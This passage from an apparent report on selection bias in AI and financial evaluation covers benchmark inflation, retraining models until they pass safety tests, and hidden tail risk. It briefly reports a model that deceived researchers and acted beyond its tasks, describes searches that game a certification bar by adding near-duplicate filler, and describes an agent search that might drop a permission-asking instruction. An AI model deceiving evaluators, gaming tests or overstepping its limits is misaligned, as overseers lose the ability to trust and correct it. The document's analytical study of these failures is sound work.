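The effect can be large. With 50 trials and a standard deviation of 0.5 in annual Sharpe ratios, the bar is 1.14. If the search adds 50 candidates with average ratios, the standard deviation falls to 0.35 and the bar to 0.89. A strategy with a ratio of 1.0 would now pass, although its performance has not changed. A search rewarded for certified strategies could therefore lower the bar by adding copies of a mediocre strategy to its list of trials.

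Gençay tried two defences. A variance floor, set in advance from earlier searches, limits how far the bar can fall. A high-water mark prevents the bar from falling at all, but is more conservative. It also mildly favours adding filler once a search has found a promising strategy, because unusual new candidates could raise the bar permanently.

To test the defences, Gençay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 near-average duplicates into each. The unprotected bar fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio and the floored bar by 0.05, while the high-water mark did not fall. Using the Kish estimate instead of the nominal count would make the problem worse, because duplicates raise the mean correlation and so lower the estimated count as well as the variance. The live bar therefore uses the nominal count.

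The main study covered 53 searches, each limited to 100 candidates, in which GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 proposed strategies for American shares or exchange-traded funds. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy. Of the 37 with it, 36 reported no certifiable discovery. On later data, the confidence interval for every selected strategy's Sharpe ratio included zero. The one certified strategy had a ratio of 0.58, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

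This is good evidence that the bar can screen out weak results from a search. Gençay did not plant any truly profitable strategies, so this is not evidence that a strong result would pass. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on either side, so they rule out only large profits.

One version also used the bar to end the search early, stopping once the bar had been at or above the best score for three evaluations in a row. It stopped after eight or nine trials, about a twelfth of the usual number, and the strategies it selected did about as well on later data as those from full-length searches.

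In a smaller comparison, Gençay showed the language model the current bar. When the bar could fall, the median share of near-duplicates was 69%, compared with 65% when the model was not shown the bar. When the bar could not fall, the share was 64%. The differences match the prediction, but each condition had only three searches, so they could easily be noise.

For about a hundred nominal trials, the eigenvalue method gave only 6 to 8 effectively independent return streams, and the Kish formula gave 10 to 32. These figures show how repetitive the searches were, but they may understate the selection luck, as both formulas do when candidates share some of their luck.

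### Retraining until the model passes

A developer whose model fails a safety test can retrain it and test again. If the developer stops as soon as a version passes, this is a search that uses the test to select the model.

Suppose the test misses a flawed model 10% of the time. If a developer makes 20 independent attempts and every one is flawed, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. To keep that chance at 10%, the test could miss only about 0.5% of flawed models.

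A developer with a passing model needs to know how likely that model is to be flawed. Let f be the share of candidates that are flawed, m the chance that a flawed one passes, and s the chance that a sound one passes. Then

P(flawed, given a pass) = fm / (fm + (1 − f)s)

If sound candidates pass a test 95% of the time and flawed ones pass 10% of the time, a candidate that passes has a 9.5% chance of being flawed when half of all candidates are flawed, and a 91% chance when 99% are. A pass can therefore be reassuring or nearly worthless, depending on how often training produces flawed models.

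The number of failed attempts doesn't appear in the formula, but it is evidence about f. Suppose an outsider thinks f, the share of flawed candidates, is equally likely to be 50% or 99%. If the first candidate passes, the outsider should put the chance that it is flawed at 24%. If ten candidates fail before one passes, the chance that the passing candidate is flawed is about 90%, because ten failures would be very unlikely if half the candidates were sound.

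This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that f stays the same. If retraining repairs the flaw, later candidates are more likely to be sound, and the earlier failures matter less. If retraining only teaches the model to pass the test, m rises. With half of the candidates flawed, increasing m from 10% to 50% raises the chance that a passing candidate is flawed from 9.5% to 34%.

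The correction needed therefore depends heavily on the feedback between attempts. Dwork and colleagues' argument about possible histories implies that an ordinary Bonferroni correction is enough if the developer learns only that each candidate failed and stops at the first pass, even if every attempt uses the same test. There is only one possible history before that pass, so the search is equivalent to testing a list written in advance. If the search continues after a pass, the number of possible histories grows. A hundred attempts with at most three passes have 166,751 of them. The correction fails altogether if the developer trains on transcripts from the test.

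### What a laboratory would have to disclose

An outsider can't do these calculations from the released model's score alone. A laboratory would have to publish several facts about the search:

| Disclosure | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The number of candidates that took the test, and every result | Correcting for selection and estimating how often training produces flawed models |
| How the candidates were related, including shared parents | Estimating the effective number of trials |
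| What developers learned after each failure, and what they changed | Judging whether retraining repaired the flaw or taught the model to pass |
| How often the test misses models with deliberately planted flaws | Estimating m |
| Whether the final test was new, and how many candidates took it | Deciding whether it counts as a fresh test |

Gençay published complete logs, so anyone can recalculate every decision to accept a strategy or stop a search. A laboratory might reasonably withhold details of dangerous tests, but it could still publish the counts and let an outside auditor check the rest.

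Laboratories already disclose some of this. In a change log added in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifies which of its alignment evaluations the company built after training the model. It also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026), citing *The New York Times*, reports that the model did not meet safety standards. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17.

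One model failed and OpenAI released another seven weeks later, but these facts do not show whether the second is a retrained version of the first or how many candidates OpenAI tested in between. They are therefore not enough to estimate the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra has a flaw the tests missed.

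## How large the inflation is in tests of AI systems

Laboratories publish little about their searches, so researchers have measured inflation in public rankings that list every model's result on every task, and in searches they ran themselves. Their estimates range from 0.1 to more than 20 percentage points. The inflation depends mostly on how many tasks are in the selection set and how closely matched the candidates are.

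### Public rankings

Xu and colleagues developed a correction for public rankings called RULER. Like White's Reality Check, it resamples whole tasks, but it estimates how many points to subtract from the winner's score. It uses an m-out-of-N bootstrap, in which each resample contains m tasks, fewer than the N tasks in the full set:

1. Arrange the results in a table with one row per task and one column per model.
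2. Draw m tasks at random with replacement, where m is N^0.9 rounded down. For 500 tasks, m is 268.
3. Score every model on the drawn tasks and find the winner.
4. Take the winner's score on the drawn tasks and subtract the same model's score on the full set.
5. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(m/N), because scores on m tasks are noisier than scores on N.

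The result is the correction for first place. Repeating this for the models in second place, third place and so on gives a correction for every rank.

The resamples are small because of near-ties between models. Part of the leader's advantage in the full table is luck, but an ordinary bootstrap, which draws N tasks, treats all of it as real, so the leader wins too many resamples and the estimated inflation is too low. With only m tasks, chance differences are larger and overturn a lucky lead more often. If the models are independent and equally good, and their scores follow a bell curve, the method recovers a fraction 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true inflation. For the winner of the thousand equal agents, whose true inflation is 6.6 points, an ordinary bootstrap would estimate 4.7 points and RULER would estimate 5.4.

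A much smaller m would recover more of the inflation in that case. Where models really differ, though, it would also let chance overturn the real differences, which could make the correction too large. Xu and colleagues know of no general rule for choosing m, but their corrections were fairly stable when they varied the exponent from 0.4 to 0.9.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix bugs from 12 software projects, two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%. RULER lowers both scores by 0.9 points, to 78.3%. Robustness checks, including some that account for similarities between tasks from the same project, give corrections of 1.1 to 1.2 points.

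The correction is much smaller than one based on the trial count alone, because most of the 173 entries were too weak to come first however lucky they were, and strong entries that solve many of the same tasks share much of the same random error. If all the entries had been independent and equally good, the expected-maximum formula would put the inflation at about 4.9 points.

Even so, the estimated inflation of 0.9 points is larger than the typical rise in the top score on SWE-bench Verified. That score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than the estimated inflation. The order of the leaders is also uncertain. The top two entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place entry in 26.4%. RULER groups entries whose plausible ranks overlap. Its top group has 13 entries if the plausible range covers 80% of each entry's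 resampled ranks, and 29 if it covers 99%.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The corrections for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and half exceeded one point. The table shows seven of the benchmarks. Tau2 tests agents on customer service, LiveBench's instruction-following test checks whether a model obeys detailed requests, and WildBench rates answers to real users' questions.

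| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Corrected score | Models in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
| Tau2, airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2, retail | 114 | 7 | 84.2% | 82.0% | 5 |
| Tau2, telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
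| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

The two benchmarks with 50 tasks have the largest corrections. The retail and telecom tests have the same number of tasks and models, but the telecom winner is far enough ahead of the other models to form a group of its own, so luck contributed little to its win.

To check the corrections, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half and scored them on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark. The average error in the winner's score was 2.38 points before correction and 0.73 after. Halving the number of tasks should multiply the inflation by about 1.4, so an error of 2.38 points on half the tasks implies about 1.7 on the full sets. RULER's corrections for the full sets average 1.3 points, so they are probably a little too small, as expected from the formula for equal models.

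In simulated rankings modelled on SWE-bench Verified, RULER reduced the winner's average error from 1.41 points to 0.21. It reduced the root-mean-square error, the typical distance between a winner's score and its true rate, only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because subtracting an average correction cannot remove the noise in an individual winner's score.

RULER corrects only for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains. It treats each agent's recorded answers as fixed, so it doesn't account for random variation between runs. It also omits candidates that developers discarded before submitting, so the true inflation may be larger than the correction.

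### Scoring one prompt or the whole search

A developer who has tuned a prompt may want to know how well that prompt will do on new tasks. Alternatively, the developer may want to know how well the procedure works: if someone ran the same search again on new examples and deployed whatever prompt it returned, what score should they expect? The answer for the prompt matters when deciding whether to release it. The answer for the procedure matters when deciding whether tuning is worth its cost, or which of two models benefits more from it. Zhang and colleagues define the procedure's performance as

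θ(B) = E[μ(W, â(B; D))]

Here D is the set of examples used for tuning, B is the budget, â is the prompt the search returns, W is a new task and μ is the expected score of â on W. The average is over new examples, new tasks and the randomness of the search.

Running a search many times is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues' method, SIREN, starts from one finished search. It takes the shortlist of prompts that the search kept and a separate pool of tasks:

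1. Split the pool at random into two halves.
2. Score every prompt on the first half, and give each a weight proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is its score between 0 and 1 and τ is a constant. A smaller τ concentrates the weight on the best prompts.
3. Score every prompt on the second half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat this for ten splits and average the results.

The weights act as probabilities, so SIREN estimates the expected score of a prompt drawn at random from the shortlist, with better prompts more likely to be drawn. Zhang and colleagues use smooth weights instead of choosing the top prompt because that choice can flip when two prompts nearly tie, which makes confidence intervals unreliable. In their simulations, the coverage of a nominal 95% interval fell as low as 89.8% when the top prompt was chosen, but never below 93.7% with smooth weights.

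The tests used the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Combining these two subjects with eleven open models, four budgets and two tuning methods gave 176 cases. The tuning methods were random search and DSPy, a software library that optimizes prompts. The table compares three ways of reporting the result with a reference value for SIREN's own rule, in percentage points.

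| Questions and tuning method | Winner's score on all questions | Winner chosen on one half, scored on the other | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

Most of the one to three points by which the winner's score appears too high are not due to luck. The experiments set τ to 1, so a prompt that scores 40% gets only about a tenth more weight than one that scores 30%. SIREN's figure is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlist, and the best prompt really is better than average. For one model on the mathematics questions, the winning prompt scored 32.4%, while SIREN's reference was 21.3%. When the prompt was chosen on half the questions and scored on the other half, the average was still 32.3%, so luck explains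 almost none of the 11-point gap.

The half-and-half column gives a better estimate of the luck, because it uses different questions to choose the prompt and to score it. The winner's score on all questions is 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the score in that column. This gap slightly overstates the inflation, since a prompt chosen on half the questions will tend to be slightly worse than one chosen on all of them. Zhang and colleagues also report an error of only 0.22 points when they compare the winner's score with a target for the rule of deploying the top prompt. That calculation treats the observed questions as the whole population, so it leaves out the luck of which questions were on the exam.

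The difference between the two deployment rules affected more decisions than luck did. In 67 of the 176 cases, the winner's score and SIREN's reference led to different conclusions about whether tuning had beaten the default prompt. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the target for its own rule, the winner's score and SIREN were each correct in 165 cases.

Simulations with identical candidates show how much luck alone raises the best score. On 500 questions, the best of three prompts scored 1.5 points too high and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points too high. Zhang and colleagues then compared two equally good systems, reporting the best of 50 prompts for one and the best of three for the other. The system with 50 prompts had the higher reported score 94% of the time. In a similar simulation, an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the best of 50 contained the true value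 only 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, the whole interval was above the true value.

SIREN's figure still depends on one finished search, so it may differ from θ(B), which averages over repeated searches. Zhang and colleagues reran a search on law questions ten times and compared its average performance with the SIREN rule from a single run. The difference was half a point, but its 95% interval ran from −3.0 to 1.9 points, too wide to show that the two agree.

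### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Inflation is much larger when a search reuses a very small selection set. Hu and Tang had small Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions. In each generation, the model was given its current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. Under the greedy rule, the loop adopted the best-scoring version whenever it scored higher than the current instruction on the selection set. For the main study, Hu and Tang fixed their hypotheses in advance and ran every setting eight times. They estimated true accuracy to within about two points using a separate set of 600 tasks that the loop never used.

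| Model size and task | Inflation with 16 tasks | Inflation with 64 tasks | Inflation with 256 tasks | True gain with 16 tasks | True gain with 256 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, sorting questions by type | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, sorting questions by type | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, sorting bank customers' messages | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
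| 1.5 billion, school mathematics | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The average inflation falls from 16.7 points to 2.6, a factor of about 6.5, when the selection set grows from 16 tasks to 256. If all the candidates were equally good, 16 times as many tasks would reduce it only by a factor of four. It falls further here because selection on a larger set depends more on real differences between candidates and less on luck.

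With 16 bank messages, the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, so someone reading only the loop's log would see steady improvement.

Most of the proposed rewrites were harmful. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. The later rewrites lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points on average. Using a stronger model to write them made little difference.

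Bad proposals make the log more misleading. A rewrite that truly lowers accuracy by one standard error of the measured difference has a 16% chance of appearing to help. When it does, its measured gain exceeds its true effect by 1.53 standard errors on average. In the main study, greedy loops with 16 tasks accepted 69 changes, 19 of which lowered accuracy on the 600 outside tasks.

A one-sentence instruction is easy to improve, so Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that was already good. With 16 tasks, the loops' reported gains averaged 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages, while the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 tasks, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the results of the others, so this comparison is weaker evidence than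 the main study.

### Prompt optimizers

The same problem affects tools that developers already use. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, which writes new prompts based on failures, and MIPROv2, which writes a fixed set of instructions and then searches among them. They compared each tool's gain on its own validation tasks with its gain on the 600 outside tasks.

| Tool and task | Reported gain, 16 tasks | True gain, 16 tasks | Reported gain, 256 tasks | True gain, 256 tasks |
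|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, question types | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, question types | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA from a strong start, bank messages | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, question types | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, bank messages | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

Hu and Tang define overstatement as the reported gain minus the true gain, which equals the final prompt's inflation minus the starting prompt's. With 16 tasks, overstatement reached 26.5 points for GEPA and 6.6 for MIPROv2. GEPA's developers reported results on separate test sets, so these results don't cast doubt on their published gains.

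GEPA tried far more candidates than MIPROv2, and it built new prompts from earlier ones that had done well on the same tasks. A formula that assumes a single round of selection among the candidates predicts part of the overstatement, but where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. MIPROv2's overstatement with 16 tasks was below the prediction. GEPA's excess probably reflects the extra luck that an adaptive search accumulates.

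The small validation set did not make GEPA's prompts worse. Both versions were allowed the same number of model calls, so GEPA could try about 91 prompts with 16 tasks but only about nine with 256. Trying more prompts roughly made up for judging each one less accurately. MIPROv2 had almost the same list of instructions in both versions, and the larger set doubled its true gain on question types. A developer may therefore have good reason to search with few tasks, but should not report the score from that search.

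### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

To keep a loop from accepting changes that score well by luck, Hu and Tang tried three rules that require stronger evidence. A significance test accepted a change only if its p-value was below 0.05. Select-then-confirm chose the best version on half the tasks and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. A Bayesian rule shrank each measured gain, using pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help.

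None of the alternatives beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 tasks, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test lowered scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points on the two question-sorting settings. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point benefit from the Bayesian rule, so it could have missed a smaller one.

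The significance test lost so much because it almost never accepted a change. With 16 tasks, a change must fix at least five to pass, and more if it breaks any. An improvement of five or ten points usually means fixing only one or two. The largest real gains often came from the first rewrite, which the test usually rejected. In 32 runs with 16 tasks, the test accepted only three changes. None was harmful, so the test prevented false positives, but it also blocked most of the progress.

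Greedy acceptance is also stricter than it looks when the loop reuses its tasks, because an instruction that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and every later candidate has to beat that score on the same tasks. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In later generations of the loops with 16 tasks, luck added about 13.6 points to the current instruction's score. In runs that scored every candidate on the outside tasks, 61% of first-generation candidates beat the current instruction on the selection set, but only 1.7% did so in generations 11 to 20. The share with a true improvement larger than the measurement error also fell, from 32% to 2.3%, so lock-in may have blocked few real improvements.

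One exploratory comparison supports this explanation. Hu and Tang gave some loops a new set of 64 tasks in every generation, which removes lock-in. Over three runs, these loops accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 for loops that reused the same tasks. Of the accepted changes, 39% were harmful, compared with 25%, and the final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3. The result is suggestive at best, because it comes from only one setting and the loops with new tasks also produced fewer valid candidates.

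Stricter rules did help when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh tasks, where lock-in cannot occur. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted a change in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for the greedy rule. Even so, more than half of the changes the Bayesian rule accepted were harmful.

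These results concern searches for higher accuracy, where rejecting a change that would raise accuracy is as bad as accepting one that lowers it by the same amount. A developer who considers one harmful change worse than ten missed improvements could still prefer the significance test.

Fresh tasks were more useful for reporting the final result. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 tasks that the loop had never used, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Shrinking the gains with the loop's own data required no extra evaluations and removed nearly all the average bias, but left a typical error of 10.7 points. Even an error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points, so a developer who wants to confirm a gain of a few points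 needs several hundred fresh tasks.

The experiments used models with at most 27 billion parameters and tasks with a definite right answer. They did not include agents that take actions or write code. Such agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next, and this added noise should increase the inflation, all else being equal.

### Why older test sets survived heavy reuse

Earlier studies of machine learning found much less damage from reusing a test. Researchers spent years comparing image classifiers on the same 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers ranked in almost the same order. Each one-point improvement on the old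 photographs came with an improvement of slightly more than one point on the new ones. If researchers had been fitting their classifiers to chance features of the old test, later classifiers would have gained less on the new photographs.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could see their scores on one set of data throughout a competition, while a hidden set decided the final ranking. The two sets of scores mostly agreed, with little evidence of substantial overfitting.

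Most of the difference from the newer results comes from test size. The table gives the standard error of a 75% score for each size.

| Selection set | Tasks | Standard error at 75% | Measured inflation of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement loops, small set | 16 | 10.8 points | 13 to 20 points |
| Tau2 airline and LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 6.1 points | 3 to 4 points |
| Self-improvement loops, large set | 256 | 2.7 points | 1 to 5 points |
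| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.9 points | About 1 point |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.2 points | No clear sign |

Choosing the best of a thousand independent, equally good classifiers on ImageNet would inflate its score by only 0.6 points on average. Real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so their inflation should be lower. Classifiers also improved by tens of points over the years, so luck had little effect on which ones scored best.

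The inflation may also depend on how people search. Blum and Hardt suggested that contestants who respond only to clear improvements learn little about the test, but an automated loop can act on every small difference in score. Agent developers also tend to use small selection sets because each task can take many model calls. The older results are therefore reassuring about large tests that people reuse with some restraint, but not about a loop that reuses 16 tasks for 20 generations.

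The fall of 11 to 14 points on new photographs was also far larger than any plausible inflation. Recht and colleagues attributed it to slightly harder images. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of it to noise in how the replication selected its photographs, which made the new set harder than intended. A small difference between two sets of tasks can thus matter more than selection luck, and either could explain why an agent does worse in use than in testing.

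### Safety and alignment scores

None of these studies measured inflation in a safety or alignment score, so its size there has to be inferred. Scores near 100% have a small standard error, so the inflation can be small in percentage points even when it hides the entire rate of harm. Suppose a thousand independent candidates each take an unauthorised action in 1% of tasks, and the developer tests them all on the same 500 tasks. About seven of them will take no unauthorised actions during the test. If the developer picks one of these seven, it will report a score of 100% when the true figure is 99%.

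RULER would not fully correct this inflation. A candidate with no failures on the full set scores 100% in every resample, so the correction comes only from other candidates whose few failures happen to be missing from a resample. In this example, RULER would subtract about 0.4 percentage points on average, which implies a harm rate of 0.4% when the true rate is 1%.

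## Strategies that hide rare large losses

An agent with a rare fault can pass a test of 500 tasks by luck. This is very likely when its strategy earns a steady gain in exchange for a small chance of a very large loss. Until the loss happens, its record contains only gains. Such a strategy has hidden tail exposure, where "tail" means the part of a distribution that contains rare, extreme outcomes.

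### Selling insurance against a crash

Lo illustrated the problem with an invented hedge fund called Capital Decimation Partners, which sold put options on the S&P 500. A put option pays its buyer if the index is below a fixed level, the strike price, on a set date. The economist James Hamilton, on the blog Econbrowser, compares put options to insurance because the buyer pays a premium for protection against a fall in the market, and the seller bears the loss if the market falls. The fund's options were "out of the money", because the index had to drop by about 7% before the fund owed anything.

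In December 1991, when the index was at 387, the fund had $10 million of capital and sold 2,300 puts for about $1.06 million. The puts had a strike price of 360 and expired in March. Four weeks later the index had risen to 419, the options had lost most of their value, and the fund had made $805,000, or 8.1%. If the index had instead fallen 19% to 312 by expiration, the fund would have owed about $11 million, all the money it had. The index had fallen by more than 19% in a single day in October 1987.

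Lo applied the strategy to actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999:

| | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Standard deviation of monthly returns | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Months with a loss | 6 of 96 | 36 of 96 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |

The fund had its two worst months in August and September 1998, when Russia's default unsettled markets everywhere. It then had its two best months and finished the year up 87%. No crash in those eight years was large enough to ruin it. Hamilton points out that a large enough crash will eventually ruin a fund that keeps selling puts this way, and advises against investing in a fund if all you know is that it has had exceptional returns for a decade.

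The strategy requires no forecasting skill, and Lo doubts that many investors would pay a hedge fund's fees for it if they knew what it was. They might not recognize it even if they saw the fund's holdings. Lo's second hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, holds 500 securities and sells no options. When the price of one stock fell from $40.25 to $36.50, the fund raised its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013, then sold shares as the price recovered. These trades reproduce the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put on ten million shares with a strike price of $25, although they look like those of a trader buying bargains.

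There is nothing wrong with the risk itself. Lo notes that catastrophe reinsurers take it on openly and set aside reserves for it. The problem arises when investors judge the fund by its record and so don't know they are selling insurance.

### A manager with no skill

Foster and Young (2007) give an extreme example in *The Hedge Fund Game*. Their invented manager, Oz, starts a $100 million fund and sells options that each pay $1 million if some event with a 10% probability occurs during the year. Oz sells 111 of them at the fair price of $100,000 each and puts the proceeds and the investors' money into government bonds yielding 4%, so the fund can always pay what it owes.

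Each year there is a 90% chance that the event doesn't occur and the fund returns 15.5%. If the event does occur, the fund pays out $111 million and has about $4.5 million left. The average return is about what the bonds pay, yet Oz has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of going five years without the event. With the customary fees of 2% of assets and 20% of excess returns, Oz can expect to earn over $19 million over five years, even counting the cases where the fund collapses.

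Foster and Young generalise this into a theorem. Let xₜ be the fund's growth in year t divided by the growth of a benchmark, so that 1.05 means beating the benchmark by 5%. For a manager with no skill, the expected value of xₜ is 1 in every year, whatever has happened before. The theorem states that such a manager can still produce any target sequence x₁, …, x_T, with each term at least 1, with probability

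1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

To prove it, count money in units of the benchmark, so that a sum invested in the benchmark keeps a constant value. Suppose the fund has w units at the start of year t. The manager picks an event that is unrelated to the benchmark and has probability 1 − 1/xₜ, then sells c options that each pay one unit if the event occurs. Assume that buyers pay the expected value, 1 − 1/xₜ. For the fund to be able to pay every option in full, it must hold c units:

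w + c(1 − 1/xₜ) = c, which gives c = xₜw

The event doesn't occur with probability 1/xₜ, in which case the fund keeps all c units and has grown by exactly the target factor xₜ. Otherwise it pays out everything. If the manager uses an independent event each year, the chance of hitting every target is the product of the yearly chances, which is the formula above. The expected growth factor each year is xₜ × 1/xₜ = 1, so the manager has no skill by the definition.

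Modest targets are easy to sustain. The table gives the chance that a manager with no skill beats the benchmark by the same amount every year without a collapse:

| Excess return per year | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 3% |

More frequent reporting doesn't change these figures. A manager who reports daily needs only a tiny excess return each day, with a correspondingly tiny chance of collapse, and over ten years the daily chances compound to the same total.

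Concentrating losses in one rare disaster keeps the rest of the record clean. A manager with no skill who shows a 5% excess return in ordinary years must offset those gains with losses in other years. These bad years make up 4.8% of all years if the manager loses the whole fund, but 9.1% if the manager loses half of it. Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where managers want investors to think well of them. Managers may give up profitable trades for losing ones that make them look skilled for a while, and the best way to construct such trades is with hidden tail risk.

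Foster and Young note that skilled managers can sell options too, so evidence of skill doesn't rule out hidden exposure. In the published version of their work, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), they conclude that no pay scheme, even one with deferred bonuses or clawbacks, can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on returns alone. An investor needs either a test that allows for losses that haven't happened yet or information about how the manager earned the returns.

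### Evidence from real funds

Real funds carry this kind of exposure, though usually far less than Lo's hypothetical fund. Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, found that many equity strategies had payoffs resembling those from selling a put option on the market. In Lo's figures for 1996 to 1999, funds that invested in emerging-market shares gained only 0.16% for each 1% rise in the S&P 500 but lost 1.49% for each 1% fall.

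In *The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments*, Jurek and Stafford (2013) compared a broad index of hedge funds with simple portfolios that sold S&P 500 puts every month from 1996 to 2010. They set each portfolio's leverage so that its average return equalled the funds' average return before fees. The portfolios also matched the funds' losses in 1998 and 2008 and their flat performance after the internet bubble burst. One portfolio sold puts about as far out of the money as those of Capital Decimation Partners, but with less than a third of the leverage.

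The funds earned a little over 6% a year above the riskless rate after fees. Under a standard model of market risk, investors should have required only about 3%, so the funds seemed to add more than three points a year. When Jurek and Stafford accounted for the put-like losses and for the share of their wealth that endowments placed in the funds, the required return rose to between 6.9% and 8.7%. The funds fell short of that by 0.6 to 2.5 points, although the shortfall was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

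The method makes the average returns equal by construction, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. In regressions on quarterly returns, the put portfolios explained about half of the variation, while ordinary models explained 68% to 82%. The put returns also added no reliable explanatory power once the regression included other market factors.

Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2017) provide more direct evidence from individual funds in *Tail risk in hedge funds*. They measured how often a fund's worst months coincided with the stock market's worst months, and how severe the fund's losses were compared with the market's. The funds with the most tail risk went on to earn 4.68% a year more than those with the least, after adjustment for seven other risk factors. Ranking funds by return therefore tends to select those with more tail risk. The data, from 1994 to 2012, include the 2008 crash,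 so at least part of the extra return was a real reward for bearing the risk.

None of this shows that managers intend to deceive anyone. Some ordinary strategies lose money mainly in crashes. In merger arbitrage, for example, a fund bets that announced takeovers will go through, and more of them fail when the market falls. Agarwal and colleagues also found that some funds reduced their tail risk before October 2008 by holding fewer crash-sensitive shares and buying protective puts. Tail risk was higher where managers' pay depended more on incentive fees. This suggests that such pay encourages tail risk, but a manager can respond to an incentive without meaning to mislead. Foster and Young observe that investors lose the same amount whether the manager is a fraud or sincerely mistaken.

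### Why a large search favours them

If a strategy can hide rare large losses without anyone intending it to, an automated search can also end up with one. This tends to happen under four conditions.

A search can select a strategy that hides rare large losses only if at least one candidate is exposed to them. In finance this is easy, since anyone can sell options. In an agent search, a single candidate with a risky shortcut is enough. If one candidate in a thousand has such a shortcut, a search over ten candidates has a 1% chance of including one, and a search over a thousand has a 63% chance. A language model that rewrites prompts using failure reports could find one sooner. For example, if an agent failed a task because it ran out of time waiting for permission, the model may well remove the instruction to ask for permission.

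The exposure must also raise the score when the loss does not occur. The premium guarantees this for an option seller, but for an agent it depends on which shortcut the agent takes.

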